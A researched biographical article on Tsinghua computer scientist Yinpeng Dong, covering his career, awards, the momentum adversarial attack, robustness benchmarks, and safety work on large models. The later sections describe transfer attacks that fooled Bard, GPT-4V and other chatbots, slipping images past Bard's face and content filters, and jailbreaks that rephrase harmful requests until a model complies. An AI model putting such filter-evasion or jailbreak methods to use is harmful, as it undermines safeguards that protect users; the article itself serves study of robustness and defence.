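# Yinpeng Dong: career and research in adversarial machine learning and AI safety

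## Education, posts, collaborators and awards

Yinpeng Dong (董胤蓬) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he is an assistant professor in the College of AI and assistant to its dean. He studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack and how to make them more robust. As a doctoral student he worked mostly on image classifiers, which label pictures, and became known for the Momentum Iterative Method, a 2018 technique for making them mislabel images. His later work deals increasingly with large models that produce text, images or video, and includes STAIR, a 2025 method that trains a language model to reason about safety before it answers. Tsinghua lists his research areas as the basic theory of AI, machine learning, generative AI, and the safety and alignment of large models. Safety alignment means training a model to decline harmful requests and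 still help with legitimate ones.

Much of this work starts from the adversarial example, an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. If a model f gives an image x its correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x′ within a small distance ε of x for which f(x′) is not y. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct or safe outputs when an attacker chooses its inputs to make it fail. The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can therefore calculate which change to each pixel raises the error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't read the parameters, and either sends the model many inputs and observes the outputs or builds the adversarial example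 on another model and tries it on the target. Dong has given most attention to black-box attacks, which are more realistic for an outsider because companies usually keep the parameters of their commercial systems secret.

### Degrees and posts

Dong has spent his whole career at Tsinghua, apart from one summer abroad and some time in company laboratories. According to his CV from his time as a postdoctoral researcher, he entered the Department of Computer Science and Technology in August 2013 and completed his bachelor's studies in June 2017. From June to September 2016, he was a visiting student at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh. His host was Fernando De la Torre, according to an older homepage of Dong's, last updated in August 2024.

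He published two conference papers in 2016, according to the computer science bibliography dblp, one on crowd scenes and one on learning from partly labelled data. His first conference paper as lead author, on making neural networks easier to interpret, came out as a preprint in March 2017, a few months before he graduated. Adversarial examples first appeared in his paper titles that August, and at first he and his co-authors also used them to study how networks work internally. The first version of the momentum attack followed in October, one month into his doctorate.

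Dong did his doctorate in the same department from September 2017 to January 2022. In 2017 he was also a research intern at Intel Labs China, where he worked with Jianguo Li, a co-author of the momentum paper. That year the two published a paper on quantization, which stores a network's parameters with fewer bits to reduce memory use and computation. The British Machine Vision Conference nominated it for a best-paper award. Dong was also an intern at Tencent AI Lab from July to September 2018, and under NVAIL, a programme of the chipmaker NVIDIA, from 2017 to 2020.

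In January 2022 he stayed on in the same department as a postdoctoral researcher with his doctoral adviser, Jun Zhu. He held that post until February 2025, when he moved to the College of AI as an assistant professor. In July 2026 ByteDance's *2025 Scholarship Winners*, a page on which past winners comment on the award, still listed him as an assistant professor.

Dong's descriptions of his research have shifted from model robustness towards AI safety. In a 2019 statement published by Microsoft Research, he set out to understand the robustness of models by attacking them, develop more robust models, and build a comprehensive benchmark for measuring robustness. By August 2024, he was writing that he had recently turned to the trustworthiness of generative models, a topic that included robustness, safety and data poisoning (tampering with the data on which a model trains). His current homepage,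 which he last updated in November 2025, lists machine learning and AI safety as his main interests and gives his aim as a scientific understanding of frontier models as a basis for safe AI. Tsinghua's staff page groups his representative work into attacks, defences and benchmarks, which closely match his 2019 tasks, though the models tested now include language and video models.

### Collaborators

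Tsinghua, Microsoft Research and Dong's CV list only Jun Zhu as his adviser. Hang Su is best described as a senior co-author. Su has written with Dong for as long as Zhu has and about as often, and usually appears near the end of the author list, where senior researchers in this field tend to be placed. Zhu and Su were both co-authors on Dong's first conference papers in 2016, when Dong was an undergraduate. On the crowd-scene paper, Su was first author, Dong second and Zhu third.

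During his doctorate, Dong belonged to a small group whose members co-authored each other's papers. Tianyu Pang, another of Zhu's doctoral students, appears on about half of Dong's conference and journal papers up to 2021, sometimes a place or two behind Dong as first author and sometimes the reverse. Dong shared first authorship with Shuyu Cheng on a 2019 method for black-box attacks that need fewer queries to the target, and with Zhijie Deng on *Adversarial Distributional Training* (2020), a way of training more robust models. Xiao Yang worked with him on the 2020 robustness benchmark and a long series of papers on face recognition. Yang has collaborated with Dong for longer than most, and they have a joint preprint from February 2026 on how reasoning develops in language models.

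Dong began working with a second group of collaborators from 2022 on, as the doctorate ended. Xingxing Wei first co-wrote a paper with Dong that year, alongside Shouwei Ruan and Caixin Kang. The paper, *ViewFool*, tested whether unusual camera angles are enough to mislead image recognition. Xiao-Shan Gao and Yibo Miao also began working with Dong in 2022, on three-dimensional adversarial objects, and later collaborated on T2VSafetyBench, a safety test for models that generate video. Huanran Chen became a regular co-author in 2023, first on attacks that combine several models and then on classifiers built from diffusion models (the kind of model behind many image generators). Yichi Zhang is first author of MultiTrust, a 2024 benchmark for models that take in text and images, and of STAIR. Yao Huang has led papers on adversarial objects, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety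 training) and deception by AI systems.

Dong's competition teammates changed in the same way. He entered contests on adversarial attack and defence with Pang and Chao Du in 2018, and with Cheng, Yang and Dingcheng Yang in 2019. His team that won the robustness track of the 2022 International Algorithm Case Competition included Yichi Zhang and Chang Liu, but none of his teammates from 2018 or 2019.

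His place on the author lists changed too. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, and the corresponding author answers for the paper and has often supervised it. A count of the 80 conference, workshop and journal papers that dblp listed in March 2026, preprints left out, gives this picture:

| Years | Papers | Dong listed first | Jun Zhu among the authors | Hang Su among the authors |
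|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 2020–2022 | 23 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| 2023–2025 | 43 | 1 | 17 | 24 |

The only first-author paper in the last row is a 2023 benchmark of object detection for self-driving cars. Dong was also first author of a workshop paper that year on attacks against Google's chatbot Bard, but the count excludes it because dblp lists it only as a preprint. He has not been first author of a paper since. The count also excludes five conference papers from late 2025, none of which has him as first author.

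Meanwhile, Dong's homepage starts to mark him as corresponding author, on two papers from 2022, three from 2023, eight from 2024 and six from 2025. He made these marks himself, and his older CV adds one for 2024, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the increase is clear. For example, he was third of six authors on the July 2024 preprint of T2VSafetyBench, but last and corresponding author on the version at the NeurIPS conference that December. The table also suggests growing independence from Zhu, who is on nearly all the early papers but fewer than half of those since 2023, while Su's share has fallen much less.

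Dong was lead author on the attacks of 2018 and 2019, which are largely his own work. Other people, many of them junior to him, are the first authors on the safety benchmarks and training methods of 2024 and 2025, where his role was more probably direction and supervision. His individual contribution is even harder to judge in a few recent papers, such as *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of how AI systems deceive and what can control it, which has dozens of authors from many institutions.

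### Fellowships and awards

Dong's CV lists a rank for most of his awards, such as "Top 10 in China". Outside evidence fully supports some of these ranks and only partly supports others.

The Microsoft Research Asia Fellowship of 2019 is the best documented of Dong's awards. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory gives it to doctoral students in the Asia-Pacific region who do computing research. For the 2019 round, Microsoft Research chose 12 fellows, including Dong, from more than 100 nominees at 31 institutions. HKUST's *PhD Student Received Microsoft Research Asia Fellowship*, a notice about another winner that year, gives the number of candidates as 101, so about one in eight won. Microsoft's word "nominated" suggests that the universities had already screened their candidates, in which case the fellowship was harder to win than that figure implies. HKUST describes the prize as cash and a three-month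 research visit. Microsoft Research (2016), a programme page since updated with the terms for 2022, lists $10,000, a senior researcher as mentor and the chance of an internship. Dong lists no internship at Microsoft, so he may never have taken up the visit.

Dong's CV says he received the Baidu Fellowship, which the Chinese search company Baidu awards to AI students, in January 2020, and places him in the "Top 10 Worldwide". That number is plausible, since Ji's *Qin Libo, Ph.D. student of Computing Department, won the 8th Baidu Scholarship* reported ten winners from China and abroad in the eighth round. Dong's own account is the only evidence that he was among the winners in his year.

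ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, confirms that Dong won its scholarship but does not give the date, which Dong says was November 2020. It also does not confirm his claim that only ten people in China received the award. The scholarship gives young researchers money and contact with the company's own researchers. Another winner on ByteDance's page says the most unexpected benefit was regular sessions with industry researchers. Dong says the scholarship strengthened his commitment to AI safety, which he calls his "long-standing research focus", though in 2020 he would probably have described that focus as adversarial robustness.

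Dong received the dissertation award of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, in December 2022. Doctoral theses from all subfields of computer science compete for it. CCF (2021), announcing the winners for 2020, said that it created the award in 2006 and honours at most ten authors a year; in that round it chose ten and named nine more as nominees. The award has since been renamed an "incentive programme", which is also the Chinese name Dong gives for his. Peking University's *Yajing Zheng was selected into the "CCF Doctoral Dissertation Incentive Program"* (2024) reported nine theses selected and five nominated for 2023. Dong's "Top 10 in China" is therefore consistent with the award's rules before and after his year, although the source for his place on the 2022 list is again his own pages.

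Two postdoctoral programmes supported Dong's research after his doctorate. He entered Tsinghua's Shuimu Tsinghua Scholar Program in January 2022, when his postdoctoral post began, and the China National Postdoctoral Program for Innovative Talents followed in June. In July 2023 he received Tsinghua's award for outstanding postdoctoral researchers, by his account as one of ten at the university.

The latest entry is an Asian Trustworthy Machine Learning Fellowship, from August 2024. Dong gives only the name and date, but the name suggests his present field, since researchers use "trustworthy machine learning" to cover work on robustness, safety, privacy and fairness.

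Some of the early prizes are better evidence of how quickly other researchers noticed him. In November 2018, a little over a year into his doctorate, he received an award from the CCF's computer vision committee that, by his account, went to only three students in China who were in the first three years of their doctorates. In April 2019 VALSE, a Chinese computer vision community, gave the momentum paper one of its student paper awards. In December 2019 his department gave him and Pang a joint scholarship for their research on adversarial robustness.

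### Professional service

Dong has helped organise workshops at the main machine learning and computer vision conferences since 2021. The six he lists up to 2023 are all about adversarial machine learning. The two from 2025 are about safe multimodal systems, which take in more than one kind of input, and test-time scaling, where a model gets better answers by computing longer on each question. He has also run public contests, and is first author of reports on two of them, from 2021 and 2022. Tsinghua credits him with organising an "AI Security Challenger Program" built on his group's testing platforms. In June 2023 he lectured in a CCF course on robust machine learning.

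He reviewed papers for most of the large conferences during his doctoral and postdoctoral years. In 2025 he became an area chair at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences, and he lists the same role at AAAI and ICLR for 2026. Area chairs oversee the reviewers for a batch of submissions and recommend which papers to accept.

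## Experiments on image classifiers

### The momentum attack

Most attacks on an image classifier start from its loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an image x with correct label y. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker changes the image's pixels to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient ∇J, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.

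The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This would be the best move if the loss were linear, but the loss usually curves within that distance, so the attack often fails even against the model used to compute the gradient. The iterative version takes T smaller steps of size α = ε/T and recalculates the gradient after each one. It fools that model nearly every time, but its adversarial examples fool other models less often than FGSM's do. This is a problem for an attacker who can neither read the target's parameters nor query it, and so relies entirely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another.

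Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put the poor transfer down to overfitting. Networks that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, which is why adversarial examples transfer at all. But each network also has irregular pockets near an image where it errs and the others don't, and an attack that always follows the latest gradient easily ends up in one. The remedy came from ordinary network training. Momentum keeps a running total of earlier gradients, so that one unusual gradient is less likely to turn the search around. Each step of the Momentum Iterative Method (MIM, or MI-FGSM) makes two updates:

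gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and gₜ is the running total, which starts at zero. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the method is the plain iterative attack. It worked best with μ at about 1, where every earlier gradient counts in full. Dividing each gradient by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts all steps on the same scale, because raw gradients vary in size. The sign function keeps only a plus or a minus for each pixel.

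Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, and ε = 16, T = 2 and μ = 1, so α = 8. If the first gradient is (3, 1), its absolute values sum to 4, so g₁ = (0.75, 0.25). Both entries are positive, so the image moves to (108, 108). Suppose the gradient there is (−1, 4). Dividing by 5 gives (−0.2, 0.8), and adding g₁ gives g₂ = (0.55, 1.05). Both entries are still positive, so the image moves to (116, 116). The plain iterative attack would have followed the signs of (−1, 4) to (100, 116), undoing its own change to the first pixel.

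For the experiments, the group took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that all seven of its test networks classified correctly. Four of the networks had ordinary training. The other three had ensemble adversarial training, which means that they had also learned from adversarial examples made on several networks. With ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks, adversarial examples made on the network Inception v3 had these success rates:

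| Target | One step | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum more than doubled the iterative attack's success against the ordinary black-box networks. Two measurements fit the overfitting explanation. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, the plain attack transferred less and less, while the momentum attack's success stayed high. Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions with momentum. Dong and his coauthors also suggested that steadier steps cancel out less, as in the two-pixel example, so the total change to the image is larger, which may by itself improve transfer. It is hard to distinguish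 the two explanations using these measurements.

Since momentum alone did little against the adversarially trained networks, the group also attacked several networks at once. Earlier researchers had done this by averaging the networks' output probabilities. Dong and his co-authors got better results by averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. With Inception v3 as the target, the best iterative attack using one other network and no momentum succeeded 37.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised that to 69.8%, using three source networks without momentum gave 72.1%, and combining the two gave 87.9%. When the group held out one adversarially trained network and attacked the other six, momentum roughly doubled the success rate against the held-out network, to between 23.3% and 40.3%.

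### The 2017 competition and later attacks

The method had its first large outside test in a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). The competition had separate tracks for non-targeted attacks (which only have to cause a wrong label), targeted attacks (which have to cause a particular wrong label) and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 and allowed 500 seconds. Attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence earned a point for each image it labelled correctly. The organisers then scaled the totals to between 0 and 1.

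Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a report that the organisers wrote with Dong and other leading entrants, give the final scores. Dong's team came first in every track:

| Track | Entries | Dong's team | Second place | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |
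| Defence | 107 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |

The non-targeted entry used momentum to attack eight networks at once and won by only half a percentage point. In the targeted setting, the team observed no transfer, so it attacked several widely used public networks. It probably succeeded partly because rivals had built their defences on those networks.

The winning defence was a denoiser, a network that estimates the adversarial noise in an image and subtracts it before classification. The team trained it to restore the classifier's internal response to the clean image rather than the pixels, as an ordinary denoiser does. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the entry used four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and trained on 14 kinds of attack. Against the attack that hurt it most, it did far worse than its average,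 labelling only 11.8% of images correctly. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, belonged to the entry in 24th place. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defences of this type fail once the attacker knows about them.

By Dong's account, his teams took second place in one track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge and won events at GeekPwn, a Chinese security contest, in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

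Other researchers improved on the momentum attack (MI-FGSM) within months. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined momentum with random changes to the input, and fooled a selection of the competition's top defences and baselines 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for Dong's winning entry. Many more variants followed. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds a further refinement to MI-FGSM and seven later momentum-based attacks, and generally raises their success rates. MI-FGSM has long been surpassed as the strongest transfer attack, but researchers still build on it and use it for comparison. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, tests a new defence against it, among other attacks. Tsinghua University says that the momentum paper has over 3,600 citations and that platforms from Google, OpenAI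 and IBM list the method as a benchmark algorithm.

### Comparing defences by whole curves

While attacks improved, the evidence for defences was often poor. Researchers typically tested a new defence against a few attacks at one value of ε and reported a single accuracy, and a new attack soon broke the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that a common cause was defences that leave the attacker without a usable gradient. Standard attacks fail against these defences, but adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by approximating the gradient.

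Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make comparisons fairer. On a new platform, ARES, they ran 15 attacks against 16 models, eight for ImageNet and eight for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They plotted how accuracy falls as ε grows and how it falls as the attacker takes more steps or sends more queries. They included the second kind of curve because a defence that lasts 100 steps is harder to break than one that lasts 10, even if accuracy ends at zero for both.

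Which of two models appears more robust can depend on the perturbation size used to test them. Of two adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10, TRADES is more accurate than PGD-AT under white-box attack at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The example is limited, though, because 0.15 is about 38 on the scale of 0 to 255, more than twice the largest change allowed in the 2017 competition. At the more usual 8, TRADES did better against every white-box attack in the comparison. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, also found that measurements at single points miss important differences between classifiers.

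Adversarial training produced the most robust models in the benchmark, and they also resisted kinds of change they had not been trained on. They were less accurate on clean images, with 87.3% for PGD-AT and 84.9% for TRADES, against 92.6% for an ordinary network. Defences that add randomness did well against attackers who could only send queries. One kept 79.7% accuracy against a query attack that reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. A white-box iterative attack reduced the same defence's accuracy to 23.5%, so the randomness had mainly made the attacker's search unreliable.

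Dong's own attack, MIM, transferred better than the plain iterative attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggested that the plain attack overfits more on large images, leaving more overfitting for momentum to correct.

The 2019 experiments cover only image classifiers, so Tsinghua's description of ARES as the first comprehensive robustness benchmark for deep learning models is too broad. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) offered a simpler alternative, a public leaderboard that scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. The leaderboard grew to more than 120 models, and Dong's group later used AutoAttack at fixed values of ε to test its own defence. The group kept the robustness curves in a successor, ARES-Bench. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents ARES-Bench as a response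 to benchmarks that had fallen behind new models and rarely tested natural changes in images alongside attacks.

### A classifier built from a diffusion model

In 2023 adversarial training still led the robustness benchmarks, but it had a known weakness: it protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, looked for a defence without that limit. A diffusion model learns to generate images by predicting the noise in noisy ones, and some versions also take a label as input. To classify an image, the group adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. If every label is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem turns the errors into probabilities:

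p(y | x) = exp(−L(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(−L(x, k))

L(x, y) is the weighted squared error of the noise prediction under label y, averaged over many noise levels. The sum runs over all labels k. With two labels and errors of 2 and 3, the first label gets a probability of 73%. The formula is exact only if the error tracks the model's true likelihood perfectly, which it doesn't in practice. Two other groups turned diffusion models into classifiers in a similar way at about the same time, but they did not study attacks.

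By itself, this classifier had a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of only 35.94% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The group found that the classifier predicted noise poorly on attacked images, so they added a preliminary stage that moves the image in five small steps, by at most 8/255 per pixel, towards images that the diffusion model rates as more probable. This stage accumulates normalised gradients with a decay factor of 1, as does the momentum attack that made Dong's name. Robust accuracy rose to 75.67%, compared with 70.90% for the best adversarially trained model. The gap was far wider under an attack that slightly bends the image, at 89.45% compared with 2.93%.

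These comparisons use few images because the attacks take so much computation. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 512 images. The group used 256 images from a simplified version of ImageNet, where its lead of under two percentage points amounts to four or five images.

The classifier itself is also slow. An earlier version predicted the noise separately for each label and took 9.86 seconds per image. The group modified the network to predict the noise for all labels at once, which cut the time to 1.43 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 for an adversarially trained network. The paper describes robustness as intact after this change, but its own results show a fall from 80.07% to 75.67%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, reports that Dong's classifier takes several hundred times as much computation to run as its own method.

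Tsinghua University says that this line of work was the first to show that generative classifiers can achieve optimal robustness. The 2023 paper supports that only for an idealised model. Chen and colleagues worked out what a diffusion model would predict if it had the lowest possible error on both the training and test images, and a classifier built from those predictions reached 100% robust accuracy. Such a model has in effect memorised every test image with its correct label. It classifies a picture by its closeness to the stored images, and a change of 8/255 per pixel will rarely bring a picture closer to another class than to its own original. A perfect score is therefore almost guaranteed and gives little idea of what a trained model can do. The trained classifier correctly classified 75.67% of attacked images.

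Tsinghua also cites a follow-up, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024). Certified robustness guarantees that no change below a given size can alter the label a classifier gives a particular image. That is valuable, but it doesn't make a classifier optimally robust. The results support the narrower claim that the diffusion classifier beat adversarial training in the group's main test, where earlier generative classifiers scored 8.2% or less.

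It is unclear whether the 75.67% would hold up under a stronger attack. In the same paper, the group used exact gradients to cut the robust accuracy of DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model before an ordinary network classifies them, from 71.29% to 44.53%. The group tested its own classifier with several attacks designed for it, and none did noticeably better than the standard one. But it had only enough memory to run the exact-gradient attack on a version with one preliminary step instead of five. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, had already shown with a counterexample that a defence can pass the usual checks and still appear strong only because its gradients are obfuscated.

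Attacks on diffusion-based cleaning have since become stronger. Wang, Fu and colleagues concluded in *DiffHammer* (2024) that earlier tests had overestimated its robustness. In *TARO* (2026), two standard cleaning methods, one of them a form of DiffPure, fall to 0.0% under DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth changes that a denoiser struggles to remove. Two other cleaning methods kept 85% and 90% in the same test. Dong's classifier doesn't rely on a separate ordinary network that an attack could fool, but its preliminary stage is a form of cleaning. Nobody appears to have published a test of these newer attacks on it, so its 75.67% result has been neither lowered nor independently confirmed.

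### Cameras, faces and cars

Dong has also studied whether such failures occur in systems used in the physical world. In 2019 he and his co-authors showed that an attacker could fool a working face recognition system using only its final decisions. The 2023 benchmark for self-driving cars covered ordinary disturbances such as bad weather and sensor faults. Detectors that relied on cameras alone were very vulnerable, while those that combined cameras with laser scanners were more robust. He also worked on defences against adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on an object or a face. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that an ImageNet classifier defended by DiffPure had only 10.5% and 15.2% accuracy against two patch attacks, while the group's method, DIFFender, had the highest robust accuracy of the defences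 tested.

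## Tests and safety training of large models

### Bard and GPT-4V

In mid-2023 Google's chatbot Bard began to accept images as well as text. Researchers had already fooled several open-source multimodal models, which typically convert an image into numbers with a vision encoder and pass those numbers to a language model. In *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether commercial systems would be harder to fool. These systems were much larger, had secret designs and included extra safeguards.

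The group changed the pixel values of 100 images by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the same limit as in the momentum experiments. It used public models to compute the changes, relied on transferability to fool the commercial ones, and asked each chatbot to describe the images. An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot misidentified the main object.

| System | Wrong main object | Refused the image | Wrong on the unaltered image |
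|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Bard, for example, mistook a panda's face for a painting of a woman's face. The paper ranks Bard as the most robust of the four, but its lead over Bing Chat is small for a test of 100 images, and Bing Chat, unlike Bard, often detected the noise and declined to answer. Bard also had one filter that rejected faces and another that rejected violent or pornographic pictures. The group got between 4% and 38% of face photographs past the first filter, depending on the image set and the size of the change, and 36 of 100 pictures past the second.

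Dong explained his motive in *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026), an interview with the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技. Many researchers believed at the time that new abilities emerge once a model is large enough, and he wanted to know whether robustness was one of them. He expected that it wasn't, because large models, like small ones, learn statistical patterns from data.

The large models were still vulnerable, but the results don't show how much size matters, because the companies had not disclosed how their models were built and the group did not run smaller models on the same test. The weakness may also have had little to do with the language model. Against Bard, an attack on the vision encoder succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 10% for one aimed at the written description. The group suggested that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do. If so, a larger language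 model would help only a little, since it would still receive false information about the image from the encoder.

Dong dates his group's work on commercial multimodal models to September 2023, when the group tested Bard. It added GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 13 October. Tsinghua University says that this work was the first to break commercial multimodal models "such as GPT-4o and Gemini", and DeepTech repeats the claim, but the paper tested neither. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Google later renamed Bard as Gemini, which probably explains why Tsinghua mentions Gemini. Tsinghua also credits the momentum method, but the group used a newer one, the common weakness attack, together with a technique from other researchers.

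The claim to have been first is more plausible for the systems the group did test. According to the paper, earlier studies had mainly considered open-source models. Dong also told DeepTech深科技 that researchers at Berkeley wrote to ask how his team had done it, because they had not achieved similar results.

### OpenAI's test of o1

Tsinghua's next claim, that OpenAI used the work to evaluate its reasoning model o1, is largely correct. The group had published its altered images in a code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), and invited others to try them on more models. OpenAI's study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a version of o1 that accepts images. The more computation o1 used for reasoning, the more of the altered images it identified correctly. Its accuracy on the unaltered originals also rose, so part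 of the gain may have come from better recognition in general.

OpenAI reused images that the group had made more than a year earlier to fool Bard. It did not run the attack against o1 to make new ones, which would have been a harder test. The images were also a small part of a study mostly about text.

Dong explained to DeepTech that attacks on text need different methods from attacks on images. An attacker can follow the gradient to change a pixel by a tiny amount, but words are separate units, so the attacker has to search among substitutes. A small change to a sentence is also harder to define. For chatbots, the main concern is the jailbreak, in which an attacker may rewrite a request completely as long as the model still gives the harmful answer.

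In OpenAI's text experiments, longer reasoning made many attacks fail, although the company had not trained the models against them. Human testers needed 11 attempts on average to break o1-preview at its lowest reasoning setting and about 23 at its highest. But more reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could keep rephrasing a harmful request until it looked innocent. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, since some of the rephrased requests no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

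### STAIR

By 2025, Dong's group was training models to use reasoning for safety. Standard safety training carries an alignment tax, a loss of general ability as the model becomes safer. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. After they fine-tuned it to imitate answers from a mix of safety and helpfulness data, the model resisted jailbreaks only slightly better, and its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 25.6% to 9.2%.

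STAIR attributes models' poor protection against jailbreaks to instant refusals. A model learns to begin with an apology when a request looks harmful, but if a jailbreak disguises the request well enough to avoid that opening, the model usually complies. The STAIR method trains the model to examine the request before answering. Dong told DeepTech that OpenAI's o1 inspired the idea in late 2024, because some requests contain traps that even a person would need time to notice. Dong, Jun Zhu and Yichi Zhang were corresponding authors, and Dong listed the company RealAI as his second affiliation.

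The first stage trained Llama to respond with a series of titled reasoning steps and a final answer. Llama learned to imitate examples that the group made by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 20,000 requests, half of them about safety, in this format. Where the steps identified a harmful request, the final answer was a clear refusal.

In the second stage, the model produces its own training data through Monte Carlo tree search. For each request, it writes several possible first steps, then several continuations of a chosen step, and so on, forming a tree. When a branch reaches a final answer, the model rates that answer and the program passes the score back to every step that led there, so steps that tend to lead to good answers end up with high values.

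The model gives each answer one rating for helpfulness, H, and one for safety, S. Both run from −1 to 1, and S is positive only if the answer is safe. The reward is

R = S · H + 2S

This is the same as S · (H + 2). Since H + 2 is always positive, safe answers always get a positive reward and unsafe ones a negative reward. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime. Detailed instructions might get S = −1 and H = 1, for a reward of −3. A curt refusal with S = 1 and H = −0.5 gets 1.5, and a refusal that also offers a useful legal alternative, with H = 0.5, gets 2.5. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one, because a more helpful answer to a criminal does more damage.

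The group also wanted the reward to reduce to plain helpfulness or plain safety when the other rating is fixed at a suitable value. It proved that, if the reward is linear in helpfulness, these conditions allow only one family of formulas, and it chose the simplest member that always ranks safe answers first. The proof doesn't ensure that the ratings are accurate. They come from the same model that is being trained for safety, which avoids the need for an outside judge but may carry the model's own blind spots into the data.

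The third part is preference training. The group picks pairs of steps from the tree that follow the same earlier steps but have clearly different values. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better step more likely and the worse one less likely by minimising

−log σ( β · log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β · log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the model's probabilities for the better and the worse step, given the request and the earlier steps. π₀ is the model at the start of the round, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better step and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss to 0.22.

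The group ran three rounds of search and training, each starting from the latest model. These are the results for Llama, with three of the baselines:

| Training | Resistance to jailbreaks (0 to 1) | Harmful real-world requests refused | Win rate against GPT-4 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Imitation | 0.47 | 50.7% | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 54.8% | 15.3% | 84.2% |
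| SACPO, designed to limit the tax | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR, first stage only | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR, after three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 87.6% |

The jailbreak score averages results under two attacks using StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests. Repeated rounds of training improved the score considerably; a single round on all the prompts gave only 0.73. On a second model, Qwen-2-7B, STAIR raised the jailbreak score from 0.38 to 0.85 and the win rate from 20.1% to 26.3%. The model's mathematics score fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, so safety training still slightly reduced its ability.

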